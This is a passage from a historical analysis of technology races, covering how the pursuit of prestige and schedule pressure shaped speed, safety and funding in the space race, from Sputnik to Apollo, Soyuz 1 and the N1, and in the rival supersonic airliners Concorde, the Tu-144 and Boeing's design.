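Investors had lost most of their enthusiasm for Celera. They had valued the company at about $13.2 billion at the time of the share sale. The shares held by outsiders were worth $1.65 billion in September 2001 (Applera, 2001) and $638 million a year later (Applera, 2002). The later figure was less than the cash and short-term investments Celera had held at the end of 2000.

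The prospect of profit influenced what Celera did after the race much more visibly than how fast it worked during the race. Celera had enough money to keep working on the human sequence, but few customers would have paid for a finished version that the public project was going to give away in 2003.

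## What did the pursuit of prestige do to speed and safety in the space race?

Unlike Celera, the American and Soviet space programmes had no customers for their most famous flights, and American leaders admitted in private that they were paying mainly to be admired. If prestige works as Barnhart's theory suggests, the programmes should have spent freely on what the world could see and skimped on tests, safety margins and scientific instruments. This was the only one of the three main races in which people died, so such savings could do far more harm than in the other two.

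### A satellite built in a month

In August 1955 the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev and his colleagues announced a Soviet satellite programme before the state had officially backed it. They had planned a sophisticated satellite with scientific instruments, but Barnhart recounts that they set it aside to beat the Americans and built a "Simple Sputnik" in one month. It weighed 184 pounds (84 kilograms) and carried a radio transmitter and a crude battery that died after three weeks, but no scientific instruments. The more ambitious satellite reached orbit in May 1958 as Sputnik 3, so leaving out the instruments brought the first Soviet launch forward by about seven months.

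Historians can only guess why Korolev's team wanted so much to be first. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, expected just another rocket launch and recognized its value for Soviet prestige only afterwards. So engineers who wanted to be first seem to have started the race, and governments then continued it for prestige.

Anyone could appreciate Sputnik. People around the world picked up its signal on their radios and looked for it through binoculars. Thirty-eight days before the launch, the Soviet Union had announced a missile that could reach any part of the globe. That announcement had little effect on the international press, though the missile was a much greater danger to American cities than Sputnik was.

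### Eisenhower's reluctance

American officials had predicted Sputnik's effect. In 1946 the research organization RAND compared the likely impact of a Soviet satellite to that of the atomic bomb, and in 1955 the CIA forecast "incalculable prestige" for the first nation to launch one. An Army rocket could have put an American satellite into orbit as early as 1956. President Dwight Eisenhower chose the slower Vanguard project, which used technology from research rockets, partly because he wanted the satellite to look scientific. He also cared more about long-range missiles. Because his government had little interest in being first, it took at least a year longer than it needed to.

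Eisenhower had a secret reason for wanting a harmless scientific satellite. The CIA was developing spy satellites, and Vanguard would help establish the right to fly over other countries. Barnhart argues that once Sputnik had set that precedent, there was little security reason to launch Vanguard.

Eisenhower dismissed Sputnik as a "small ball" in the air and tried to turn the contest towards American strengths such as industry and farming. But foreign opinion seemed to be moving against him. The US Information Agency ran polls on American prestige abroad, and more than half of the Europeans it surveyed in 1960 expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States in science within a decade. In France, support for neutrality in the Cold War rose from 39% to 57% in the year to October 1958. Barnhart takes this as a sign that lost prestige might reduce American influence. The French shift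 is weak evidence, because Charles de Gaulle's return to power that year had also changed French politics.

The American public was fairly calm about Sputnik. In a Gallup poll taken about a week after the launch, only half were surprised that the Soviets had gone first, and 61% expected satellites to serve good purposes. Politicians and the press were more agitated. Lyndon Johnson, a Democratic senator who hoped to become president, held highly public hearings on the country's lack of preparation, and one of his aides predicted that the issue would "blast the Republicans out of the water". Some of the pressure to race the Soviet Union therefore came from domestic electoral politics.

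The pressure to answer Sputnik quickly soon affected a launch. Vanguard had already been delayed once, and Eisenhower made it known that he would not accept another delay, although scientists warned of possible technical problems. On 6 December 1957 the rocket exploded two seconds after lift-off in front of the world's press, and newspapers called it "Flopnik". More time might not have saved it, since new rockets often failed in those years and the next Vanguard attempt failed too. But this was a test vehicle, and the rush had turned an ordinary test into a public humiliation. Eight weeks later the Army's rocket launched the first American satellite, whose radiation counter led to the discovery of the Van Allen belts, two zones of trapped radiation around the Earth.

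Eisenhower gradually gave in. He asked Congress for an extra $1.3 billion for missiles and admitted that two-thirds of it was meant to steady public opinion. He created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) as a civilian agency, and put the giant Saturn rocket on a crash schedule for its psychological effect, although its military value was unclear.

### Why Kennedy chose the Moon

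By the 1960 election, the United States had launched more and better satellites than the Soviet Union, but few people outside the field had noticed. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the country's declining prestige and won, but at first he did little for human spaceflight. According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, he approved more money for a large rocket but no significant increase for Apollo, which then aimed only to fly around the Moon.

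On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space. Within days, an American-backed invasion of Cuba collapsed at the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy asked Johnson, now his vice president, to find a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". A Moon landing met both conditions. Everyone could understand it, and it needed a much larger rocket than either country had, so the Soviet lead in existing rockets would matter less. Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May, when the United States had 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience.

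Kennedy had considered other ways to restore American prestige, including foreign aid, medicine and desalination. He said he would have preferred something on Earth if it had been as dramatic as space, and that Congress would not pay for more medical programmes or foreign aid. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised that major space achievements bring prestige even when their scientific, commercial or military value is "marginal or economically unjustified".

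### The science that could wait

On 21 November 1962 Kennedy met NASA's head, James Webb, to discuss whether to ask Congress for about $400 million more. The *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* records their disagreement about NASA's purpose. Webb said the Moon landing was only one of the agency's top priorities. Kennedy insisted that it was the top priority, for "international political reasons", and that coming second by six months would be very serious. He said satellites for weather and communications were desirable, "but they can wait".

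Webb proposed aiming for leadership in space more generally. Kennedy replied that the United States had been claiming this for five years and nobody believed it, even though it had two or three times as many satellites as the Soviets. He compared this to a particle accelerator at Stanford that was costing $125 million. Everybody told him it made the country number one in the world, but he couldn't remember what it was. Kennedy said the country shouldn't be spending so much unless it hoped to beat the Soviets, because "I'm not that interested in space".

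Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, warned that nobody knew what the Moon's surface was like and that a landing could end in disaster, so research on the surface also needed the highest priority. Kennedy agreed and proposed a rule that work was justified if it was essential to the landing and secondary if it merely added to American leadership in space. This rule protected Surveyor, a robotic lander that NASA wanted to send in time to influence Apollo's design.

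Other space science may not have lost much. After Kennedy left the room, his budget director, David Bell, told Webb that the president meant some work was more urgent and did not want NASA to abandon the rest. Webb said he would not take money from other programmes to cover the Moon programme's overruns. He then told Kennedy, in a letter that NASA has published, that leadership in space required scientific work on a broad front. Kennedy had also said he would not spend six or seven billion dollars on such a schedule just to learn about space. So the race lowered the rank of science within the programme but may well have raised the budget for science. It probably distorted the balance between space and other government spending more than the balance within the space programme. By Kennedy's figures, the government was spending $7 billion on space and $7 million on getting fresh water from the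 sea.

### The case for a security motive

Security also played a part, because space rockets were so closely related to missiles that a Soviet lead in large rockets was more than symbolic. Apollo held the government's highest priority rating, a national security designation shared with a few missile programmes. At the 1962 meeting, Kennedy said that spending so much on space made sense only because of its "defense implications" and because the Soviet Union had made it a test of the two systems. Webb suggested that John Glenn's orbital flight had strengthened Kennedy's position in the previous month's Cuban missile crisis by showing what American technology could do.

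These considerations explain the missiles and spy satellites much better than they explain a landing on the Moon. Eisenhower's advisers thought that Sputnik revealed nothing new about Soviet military strength. In September 1963, more than two years after choosing the Moon, Kennedy told Webb that they needed to find a military use for the space programme, because otherwise "it does look like a stunt" (quoted by the JFK Library, 2011). He would hardly have needed to look for a military use if that had been his main reason for choosing the Moon.

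But prestige was partly a means to security. Johnson argued that countries would align with whichever power they believed to be the leader. If he was right, a Moon landing could win allies even if it had no military use. The two motives are therefore hard to separate completely, but the choice of project and the insistence on being first came mainly from the desire for prestige.

### How much sooner the race put people on the Moon

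The race almost certainly brought the Moon landing forward by many years. Eisenhower said that he would not "hock his jewels" for a crewed Moon flight, and Kennedy told Webb that without a contest he would spread the spending over five or ten years. No country put people on the Moon in the half-century after the last Apollo landing in 1972. That gap slightly overstates the race's effect, because the second country to land would have earned much less prestige than the first, but it suggests that neither science nor commerce would have paid for a landing in the 1960s.

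A potential rival can speed up a project almost as much as an actual one. For some time the United States was racing the Soviets to the Moon before they had decided to go. According to NASA, in November 1962 the Soviets had not yet committed to a landing and did not believe the Americans were serious. Watson and Crick had also hurried to beat Pauling to the structure of DNA when he had turned to a theory of magnetism.

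Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline also changed how NASA tested its rockets. In 1963 George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, calculated that at the current pace the first landing might not happen until 1971. He ordered "all-up" testing, in which engineers fly all the parts of a new rocket together instead of adding them over several flights. The plan had called for six uncrewed flights of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket. Mueller cut this to three, and NASA eventually made only two. The landing came in July 1969, so the change may have saved a year or two. No Saturn V ever caused a death, although all-up testing had looked like a serious shortcut.

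NASA's leaders did not want to go as fast as possible. Brainerd Holmes, Mueller's predecessor, had wanted the extra $400 million to land in 1966 instead of 1967. Robert Seamans, NASA's third-ranking official, recalled in notes on *James E. Webb's Letter to President Kennedy of 30 November 1962* that he, Webb and the deputy head, Hugh Dryden, strongly opposed this. At the meeting, Seamans warned that a crash programme might take longer than steadier work because of the time needed to sort out its troubles.

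Some of the pressure for speed came from companies that expected a profit, and the government held them back. McDonnell, which built the two-man Gemini spacecraft, had spare engineers and wanted to spend $25 million a month, but Webb allowed $16 million. Boeing offered to put 7,000 people on the first stage of the Saturn V, but Webb preferred about 4,000 because he thought the smaller workforce would do a better job. A government can thus run a race for prestige while its contractors push for speed to earn more money.

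### Voskhod

Early Soviet flights give the clearest examples of leaving out safety measures that the public could not see. In October 1964 the spacecraft Voskhod carried three men into orbit, five months before the first American crew of two. Korolev's engineers had fitted them into a version of the capsule that had carried Gagarin alone, which left no room for ejection seats or pressure suits. The crew therefore could not escape a failing rocket early in the launch and had no protection if the cabin lost its air. The dangers were obvious to the engineers, but foreign audiences knew only that the Soviet Union had launched the first spacecraft with more than one person aboard.

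In March 1965, eleven weeks before the first American spacewalk, Aleksei Leonov left Voskhod 2 and became the first person to walk in space. The mission's uncrewed test flight had ended when the spacecraft accidentally self-destructed, so the crew flew without a fully successful rehearsal. Leonov's suit stiffened in the vacuum, and he had to let out some of its air to get back inside. The automatic landing system then failed, and the crew landed the capsule by hand in a snowy forest far from the intended site.

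Many accounts blame Khrushchev for demanding the three-man flight, while The Space Review's *Fifty years later* describes both missions as big risks that Korolev took. Nobody died on either flight, and the Soviet Union achieved two more firsts, but the improvised capsule did not give it a lasting lead. No Soviet crew flew for the next two years, while ten American crews flew Gemini spacecraft and practised steering, docking and working outside them.

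### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown inside the first Apollo spacecraft due to carry a crew. The rocket held no fuel, and the launch was about three weeks away. Pure oxygen filled the cabin at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure and more than three times the pressure planned for space. A spark, probably from wiring near the floor, set fire to material in the cabin, and the crew soon lost consciousness from toxic fumes. The inner hatch opened inwards, and the rising pressure held it shut. Rescuers took about five minutes to open the hatches, and by then all three men were dead.

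NASA had ample warning that oxygen was a fire hazard. *Moonport*, the agency's history of its launch facilities, cites a 1964 review in which Emmanuel Roth told NASA that even supposedly flame-proof materials would burn in the cabin. That year Frank Hendel of North American Aviation, which was building the spacecraft, published an article that called the danger of fire "especially great on the launching pad". Five fires involving oxygen broke out at test facilities elsewhere between 1964 and 1966.

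North American also kept failing to make the progress the programme required, so in late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, who directed Apollo, led a review of the company. According to NASA, Webb was apparently unaware of the resulting report until after the fire. The company delivered the spacecraft on schedule in August 1966, but NASA's engineers found nearly 20,000 failures, errors and omissions in it (Invention & Technology's *Fire In The Cockpit!*). The system that supplied the cabin's air had to be replaced twice.

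The Apollo 204 Review Board found in its *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* that 113 significant engineering changes were outstanding when the spacecraft arrived. Nobody had shaken a complete spacecraft to see whether launch vibrations would damage it. The evening before the rehearsal, staff received 209 pages of changes to the test procedure. The board concluded that these late changes did not contribute to the accident, but they show how little time people had to prepare. Investigators later closely reproduced the accident by setting fire to a full-scale model of the cabin. NASA could have run a similar test before putting a crew inside.

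Not all of this was due to haste. NASA had used pure oxygen safely on its earlier crewed spacecraft, and the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) blamed this record for "overconfidence and complacency". Nobody had classified the rehearsal as hazardous, so no fire or medical team stood by. Designers had chosen the slow hatch because they feared that a quick one might open by accident in space. The astronauts had asked for a new hatch, but mostly to make it easier to do spacewalks and leave the capsule. Frank Borman, an astronaut who served on the review board, testified that none of them had seriously considered a fire in the spacecraft.

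Webb himself gave the best evidence that the schedule mattered. He told the Senate committee that some changes in the redesigned spacecraft used knowledge that NASA had before the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". His example was the removal of flammable material, which the committee considered the most important improvement.

After the fire, NASA restricted what could go into the cabin, designed a quick-opening hatch and set up safety offices independent of the people running the flights. The first crewed Apollo flew in October 1968, about twenty months later than planned. The fire probably delayed the moon landing by less, because the lunar module, the craft that would take two men down to the surface, was not ready to land until the summer of 1969.

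The senators disagreed about the deadline. The committee's report called it an essential tool for managing such a large programme, but said safety should come first. Edward Brooke and Charles Percy added that a landing after 1969 "would in no way be a political or technical disaster". They also worried that Apollo's management problems might never have come to light without the fire. Walter Mondale complained that when he first asked NASA officials about the Phillips report, they claimed not to know of it. Outsiders could follow the launches, but they learned about the problems in the factory only after the fire.

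### Soyuz 1

The Soviet Union lost a cosmonaut three months later. Its new spacecraft, Soyuz, had failed in all three of its uncrewed test flights. One craft was destroyed after it could not orient itself for re-entry, another had an accident that wrecked the launch pad, and the third came down in a lake with a hole in its heat shield. Managers still decided to launch two crewed Soyuz craft a day apart, dock them, and have two cosmonauts climb from one to the other.

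Most of the designers supported the decision. At least three officials objected at various stages, but majorities outvoted them. One of the three, Ivan Prudnikov, thought the improved heat shield needed more testing. The Space Review's account of the final preparations mentions 101 known anomalies in the two craft. The next day Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, wrote in his diary that he had no confidence of success but no strong grounds to object. In March he had told Warsaw Radio that unnecessary haste had killed the Apollo crew and that the Soviets were in no such hurry.

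The pressure came from Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev, and Dmitrii Ustinov, who oversaw the space programme for the Communist Party. They wanted a success after two years without a crewed flight. May Day was close, and 1967 was the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution. Smithsonian Magazine describes constant demands from the Kremlin for space spectaculars. Vasilii Mishin, who had taken over after Korolev's death in 1966, later complained that he was never allowed to work in peace. But he denied that the deadlines had caused mistakes, and insisted that nobody responsible for a system would have approved the flight without being certain that the system worked.

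Vladimir Komarov took off alone on 23 April 1967. One of the two solar panels failed to open, leaving the craft short of power, and two of the systems for orienting it did not work. Mission control cancelled the second launch and told him to come home. He managed to re-enter the atmosphere, but the main parachute stuck in its container. The reserve parachute tangled with a small braking parachute that was still attached, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres per hour.

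Investigators concluded that air pressure inside the cabin had squeezed the parachute container and jammed its contents. The three earlier flights could not have revealed this defect, because the first two craft never came down through the atmosphere in one piece and a hole in the third let the pressure equalize. Engineers later circulated another explanation, that workers had left the inside of the container rough and sticky when they baked the heat protection onto the capsule. Under either explanation, the second spacecraft had the same fault. The Space Review concludes that its three crew members would almost certainly have died as well, so the problems that ruined Komarov's mission in orbit probably saved their lives.

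One more uncrewed flight would very likely have exposed the parachute fault, though this isn't certain, because the parachute had worked in at least four drop tests and Mishin believed for years that someone had packed it badly. Even the people who objected to the launch had not thought of the parachute. But a test flight can catch problems nobody has thought of, which is a good reason to insist on a successful one before sending a crew. The Soviets did not launch another crewed Soyuz for eighteen months, far longer than an extra test would have taken.

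### Apollo 8

In November 1967, NASA planned to fly the third Saturn V as another test without a crew. Instead, that rocket took three astronauts to the Moon. The first Saturn V flight had gone very well, but during the second, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart. Engineers traced the faults and tested fixes on the ground, but did not test the fixes in flight before launching a crew.

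In August 1968 the lunar module was running late, and George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending the main spacecraft into orbit around the Moon without it. Competition gave NASA another reason to hurry. American intelligence suggested that the Soviet Union might soon send cosmonauts around the Moon, and in September a Soviet craft carried tortoises around it and back. Low's plan made engineering sense even without a rival, since it let NASA practise navigation and communications at lunar distance. But NASA probably would not have accepted so much risk so soon without a deadline and a competitor.

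Apollo 8 flew without a lunar module, so its crew had no spare engine to bring them home from lunar orbit and no second cabin to shelter in. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in April 1970, the astronauts survived by using their lunar module as a lifeboat. The same explosion would have killed the crew of Apollo 8. Frank Borman, James Lovell and William Anders circled the Moon ten times at Christmas 1968 and returned safely, to enormous public acclaim.

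Apollo 8 was a gamble, but a better prepared one than Soyuz 1. The redesigned Apollo spacecraft had carried a crew for 11 days in October, and NASA waited for the results of that flight before making its final decision. Before Soyuz 1, no Soyuz had completed a flight without a serious failure. The safe return of Apollo 8's crew is little evidence of how risky the mission was, because Voskhod's crews also came back safely.

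### Did racing cause the deaths?

Spaceflight would have killed people even without a race. Four days after the Apollo fire, another fire in pure oxygen killed two airmen in a test chamber at an Air Force base in Texas, so the Moon program was not alone in being careless about oxygen. In 1986, long after the race had ended, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing seven people. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could stiffen the rubber seals in its boosters, but managers trying to keep to a crowded launch schedule went ahead. Schedule pressure can evidently lead managers to overrule engineers even when there is no rival to beat.

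Accident rates can't settle the matter either. Between Gagarin's flight and the first Moon landing, the two countries made 33 crewed spaceflights, one of which, Soyuz 1, was fatal. Two of the shuttle's 135 flights were fatal. The rate was about twice as high during the race, but that could easily be chance, since it is based on a single fatal flight, and the technology was also newer. The count excludes the Apollo fire because it happened on the ground.

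The case against racing is strongest for Soyuz 1, because managers under political pressure launched it without waiting for a successful test flight, which would probably have revealed the fault. Racing probably contributed to the Apollo fire too, since Webb himself described changes that had to wait. But complacency contributed as much, and a slower programme that still considered the rehearsal harmless might have had the same fire. Neither shortcut saved time, because the redesign after each accident delayed the programme by well over a year.

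The deadliest Soviet launch-pad accident happened in October 1960, when a new missile exploded while crews were working on it. It killed dozens of people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who had been pressing the crews to get the missile ready. The missile was a weapon meant to reach the United States, and the Soviet government kept the disaster secret for decades. Because the motive was mainly military, the accident is not evidence of what the pursuit of prestige does to safety, but it does show that replacing a prestige race with a security race would not necessarily make anyone more careful.

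## Did budget cuts slow the races to the Moon and to supersonic airliners?

The Apollo 1 fire and the loss of Soyuz 1 each held up a space programme for well over a year. Governments could also have slowed these races by withholding money, because they paid for nearly all the work. When Celera's share price fell, the company could spend cash it had already raised, but NASA needed a new appropriation every year.

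### NASA's budget before the landing

NASA received $523 million for 1960. It accounted for 0.43% of federal spending that year, according to *Budget of NASA*. Congress then raised the agency's funding tenfold in five years.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation ($ billion) | Share of federal spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| 1961 | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| 1962 | 1.8 | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 3.7 | 2.3% |
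| 1964 | 5.1 | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 5.2 | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 5.2 | 4.4% |
| 1967 | 5.0 | 3.4% |
| 1968 | 4.6 | 2.7% |
| 1969 | 4.0 | 2.3% |
| 1970 | 3.7 | 1.9% |
| 1971 | 3.3 | 1.6% |
| 1972 | 3.3 | 1.5% |
| 1973 | 3.4 | 1.3% |

The shares are based on what NASA spent each year, often a year or so after Congress granted the money. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives a higher share for 1965, 5.3%, probably because it leaves Social Security and other trust funds out of the total. Each fiscal year began the previous July, so Apollo 11 landed in the first month of fiscal 1970.

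The early growth in Apollo's budget followed directly from the decision to race. Apollo Explorer's *Appendix 5* shows that the government's budget office had approved a request of $29.5 million for Apollo in fiscal 1962. After Gagarin's flight and Kennedy's speech, Congress provided $160 million. For the following year, NASA originally requested $617 million for Apollo.

Congress made its largest cut to a NASA request while the race was at its height. Kennedy asked for $5.7 billion for fiscal 1964 and Congress granted $5.1 billion, which was still 39% more than the year before. In October 1963, expecting the cut, NASA cancelled four crewed flights on the Saturn I, a smaller rocket than the one meant for the Moon. Within days, Mueller ordered the all-up testing that reduced the number of Saturn V test flights. NASA gave up intermediate flights and kept the deadline. Money was only part of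 the reason for the cancellations, since the flights would also have taken time and taught engineers little about the bigger rockets.

The other big cut came in 1967, when the Vietnam War was expensive and the Apollo fire had damaged NASA's reputation. Congress reduced NASA's budget request for fiscal 1968 by a tenth, but the cut hardly affected the Moon landing.

| Programme | Requested ($ million) | Granted ($ million) | Cut |
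| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo | 2,546.5 | 2,496.0 | 2% |
| Apollo Applications (later uses of Apollo's equipment) | 454.7 | 315.5 | 31% |
| Nuclear rocket engine | 74.0 | 46.5 | 37% |
| Voyager (robotic Mars landers) | 71.5 | 0 | 100% |
| All of NASA | 5,100 | 4,589 | 10% |

There is little sign that these cuts delayed the landing. In late 1962 NASA was aiming to land in 1967, and it landed in July 1969. The fire, the late lunar module and the difficulty of building the equipment caused most of the delay, though a larger budget in 1963 might have prevented a little of it. NASA's total budget fell after 1965, but by then contractors had built most of the factories, test stands and launch facilities, so Apollo would have needed less money anyway.

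Congress never imposed a serious shortage on Apollo, so the record cannot show how the program would have responded to one. Legislators who wanted to save money instead cut projects with less prestige at stake.

### The cancelled Moon flights

NASA had planned ten landing missions, Apollo 11 to Apollo 20, and flew seven of them. Webb limited the programme in August 1968, before the first landing, when he stopped production of Saturn V rockets after the fifteenth. Any further missions would eventually have required Congress to pay for reopening the production line.

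In January 1970 NASA cancelled Apollo 20 to free its rocket for Skylab, a space station developed from the Apollo Applications program. That September it cancelled two more missions and renumbered the rest, which made Apollo 17, in December 1972, the last. The three cancellations saved little compared with Apollo's total cost, because NASA had already bought the rockets and much of the other equipment.

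These cuts fell mainly on science. The last three crews each stayed on the Moon for about three days and explored in an electric car, and only the final crew included a professional geologist. The first landing had already earned most of the prestige, and later missions could not earn it again, however much more they discovered. The Planetary Society's *NASA Budget* reports that space exploration lost political support once the United States had won the race. By 1973, NASA's appropriation was less than half its 1965 level after inflation.

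Prestige still helped protect the last flights. In 1971 Richard Nixon's administration considered cancelling Apollo 16 and 17 as well. Caspar Weinberger, the deputy budget director, argued that cancelling them would encourage the belief that America's best years were over. Nixon agreed, and both missions flew.

### A poorer and more divided rival

On 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's announcement, the Soviet Union committed itself to a crewed landing. The government had already ordered a giant rocket, the N1, but had not decided what to use it for. Korolev's plans included military satellites, a lunar base and expeditions to Mars. When he asked for a decision, Khrushchev replied, "Don't let the Americans have the Moon!", and promised to find the resources. The decree that followed set the landing for 1967 or 1968.

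Soviet funding fell short of what was promised. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) refers to a 4.5-billion-rouble programme. That was about $5 billion at the official exchange rate, a quarter of the nearly $20 billion that American Spacecraft gives for Apollo, but the official rate is a poor guide to what a rouble could buy.

Soviet space projects depended heavily on the armed forces, which wanted missiles and saw little use for a Moon rocket. In January 1965 the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told air force officials that the country could not afford flights to the Moon and would not make them. His successor, Andrei Grechko, said "I won't give you money" when asked for help.

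Soviet engineers also spent a good deal of money competing with one another. Korolev wanted the N1 to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen, which could lift more and was not toxic. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading rocket engine designer, insisted on toxic propellants that could stay in a rocket's tanks for long periods. The armed forces preferred these because a missile filled with them could be launched at short notice. In 1962 an expert commission sided with Korolev, but Glushko refused to build the engines. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft engine designer who had never flown a rocket engine.

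Siddiqi recounts that Glushko then joined another designer, Vladimir Chelomey, in proposing a rival Moon rocket. The government funded their work while more than 500 organizations were building the N1, and did not drop it until 1968. The government also ran a separate project to send cosmonauts around the Moon without landing. According to a history of the Soviet programme published by NASA, Chelomey spent more than a year on a spacecraft for this project before the government cancelled it in 1965 and gave the job to Korolev. Korolev had asked for a single programme built around the N1, but officials kept two, partly because they wanted a flight around the Moon in time for the Revolution's fiftieth anniversary in 1967.

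The shortage of money encouraged designers to make unrealistic promises. In his memoir *Rockets and People*, Boris Chertok, one of Korolev's deputies, writes that the designers submitted cost estimates that were too low because officials had warned them not to frighten the leadership with many billions. One planning official advised them to include everyone they needed in a single timetable, since hardly anyone would dare to shut down a project that large. A minister who thought the landing would take six or seven years asked Chertok whether he really believed it could happen in 1967. Chertok admitted that he wasn't sure, but feared that proposing a later date would lead to indefinite delay.

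### Why nobody test-fired the N1's first stage

The N1's first stage had 30 engines, and nobody ever fired them all together on the ground. The rocket flew four times, on 21 February 1969, 3 July 1969, 27 June 1971 and 23 November 1972. Each flight failed while the first stage was still burning. The second rocket fell back onto its launch pad and wrecked it, 17 days before Apollo 11 landed.

Some of the trouble began with an attempt to save money. An early plan called for three N1 launches per landing, with the spacecraft assembled in orbit. Korolev replaced this with a single launch, which was simpler and cheaper but required one rocket to lift far more. His engineers added six engines to the original 24, cut the landing crew from two or three cosmonauts to one, and searched every system for weight to remove. They raised the rocket's capacity from 75 tonnes to about 93, but made an untried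 cluster of engines even more complicated.

Chertok explains why the number of engines worried specialists in reliability. On recent missiles, at least two launches in every hundred had failed because of the engines. Suppose that each engine on the N1 had a 2% chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure among the 42 on its three stages would be

1 − 0.98^42 ≈ 57%

compared with about 20% for the Saturn V's 11 engines. Chertok's department therefore built a system to detect a failing engine and shut it down, along with the engine opposite it to keep the thrust balanced. The system had a few hundredths of a second in which to act, and could do nothing if an engine exploded faster than that.

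Leonid Voskresensky, Korolev's deputy for testing, demanded a test of the complete stage, which would have been the best check on how the engines and the monitoring system worked together. But the stage was too big to move by rail, ship or air. Workers had to assemble it at the launch site in Kazakhstan, so it could not be tested at the existing centre near Moscow. A new stand would have cost about a hundred million roubles and taken at least three to four years, so tests could not have begun before 1968.

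Korolev refused. In December 1964 he told Chertok that he understood the benefits, but "we don't have the right to, if we want to produce the N-1." He also complained that obstinate deputies might cause the government to cut the project's funds. Chertok, who had sided with Voskresensky, reconstructed this conversation from memory decades later, but his account doesn't flatter him either, since he gave way.

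Lack of money can only partly explain the decision, since a hundred million roubles was about 2% of the programme's eventual cost. Time was a more obvious obstacle, because testing would have started in the year the landing was due. Korolev also hoped that tests of single engines would be enough. Engineers did test-fire the N1's upper stages, because they could adapt existing stands. The space journalist Anatoly Zak places those firings at a site near Zagorsk.

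But Korolev's fear of losing his funding made both obstacles harder to overcome. To ask for the stand, he would have had to admit that the project would cost more and take longer than he had promised. Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran the institute that assessed the lunar plans, later told Chertok that Korolev needed a very large rocket as soon as possible, even if the single-launch landing failed, so he could propose better missions. On this view, he accepted a greater risk of explosions to make cancellation less likely.

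Leaving out the stand probably saved no time. The N1 first flew in February 1969, so a stand finished in 1968 could have been useful before then. NASA had fired a complete Saturn V first stage on the ground in April 1965, two and a half years before the rocket's first flight.

Ground tests would probably have revealed some of the faults that destroyed the N1s. On the first flight, a fire broke out around the engines, and the monitoring system then shut them all down. Ground tests might have missed the cause of the third failure, because the exhaust made the rocket spin in a way the designers had not predicted, and a test stand would have held the stage still. The engines themselves also had too little testing. Siddiqi reports that Glushko's missile engines occupied most of the main test site, and that Kuznetsov's facilities were meagre and late.

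The government suspended the N1 in 1974, two years after the last Apollo flight to the Moon. Kuznetsov's group later certified an improved engine, and managers kept 150 in storage. An American company bought about three dozen in the 1990s, and two powered the first Antares rocket in 2013. The engines could evidently work with enough time and testing, though one destroyed another Antares in 2014.

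The Soviet N1 rocket gives some support to the worry that a racer short of money will cut tests before giving up its goal. The government underfunded the rocket but did not tell its designers to stop until 1974.

### Concorde and the Tu-144

The supersonic airliner race is in some ways a clearer test, because one of the three competitors lost its funding before it produced an aircraft. Governments hoped for profit as well as prestige, but few private investors would have paid for these aircraft. Siddiqi lists the Soviet aircraft, the Tupolev Tu-144, and the Moscow Metro among projects that combined science, great size and spectacle.

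Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde together, under a treaty that had no provision for withdrawal. Britain's new Labour government wanted to leave in October 1964 because of the cost, but its lawyers warned that France could sue for heavy damages, and by January 1965 the government had backed down. A parliament can normally cancel its own projects, but the treaty made it expensive for Britain to abandon this one. The two governments had expected to spend roughly £150 million on development and had spent more than £1 billion by the time Concorde entered service, though inflation accounts for some of the increase.

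The Soviet Union approved the Tu-144 in 1963 and first flew it on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde's first flight on 2 March 1969. The lead brought publicity but little practical advantage, because the first Tu-144 was far from ready for passengers. Tupolev's engineers redesigned much of the aircraft for production, including the wing and the position of the engines.

On 3 June 1973, a new Tu-144 broke up during a display at the Paris Air Show, shortly after Concorde had flown there. The crash killed all six people on board and eight on the ground. French and Soviet investigators reported no technical fault and left the cause undetermined. They said the pilot may have swerved on seeing a French Mirage fighter nearby, and a crew member holding a film camera may have fallen against the controls. Others blame a late change to the flight controls, or a crew determined to outdo Concorde.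 If the crew was trying to outdo Concorde, the crash was a direct result of competing for prestige, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that.

Neither aircraft was a commercial success. Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, began carrying passengers on the Tu-144 on 1 November 1977, a few days before the Revolution's sixtieth anniversary. It stopped after seven months and 55 passenger flights, soon after another Tu-144 crashed on a test flight. Concorde carried passengers from January 1976 until 2003, but only the British and French national airlines bought it, and 14 aircraft entered regular service. British Airways eventually made money flying Concorde, having paid very little for some of its aircraft, but taxpayers never recovered the cost of development.

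### How Congress stopped the American airliner

Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, the day after news broke that Pan American, the country's best-known international airline, was reserving Concordes. At the end of 1966 the Federal Aviation Administration, which ran the programme, chose Boeing to build it. The aircraft would have been larger and faster than Concorde, with about 300 seats, and airlines ordered 122, according to the history site HistoryLink. Boeing's first design had wings that swung backwards in flight. These proved too heavy and complex, so the company had to start again with fixed wings, and by 1971 it had still not finished a prototype.

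By then many Americans no longer wanted the aircraft. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise around airports and the sonic booms, and some scientists warned that exhaust gases might damage the ozone layer. Nixon defended the project in his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, saying America had always been willing to "maintain technological leadership". He promised that production would not begin until all environmental concerns had been satisfied.

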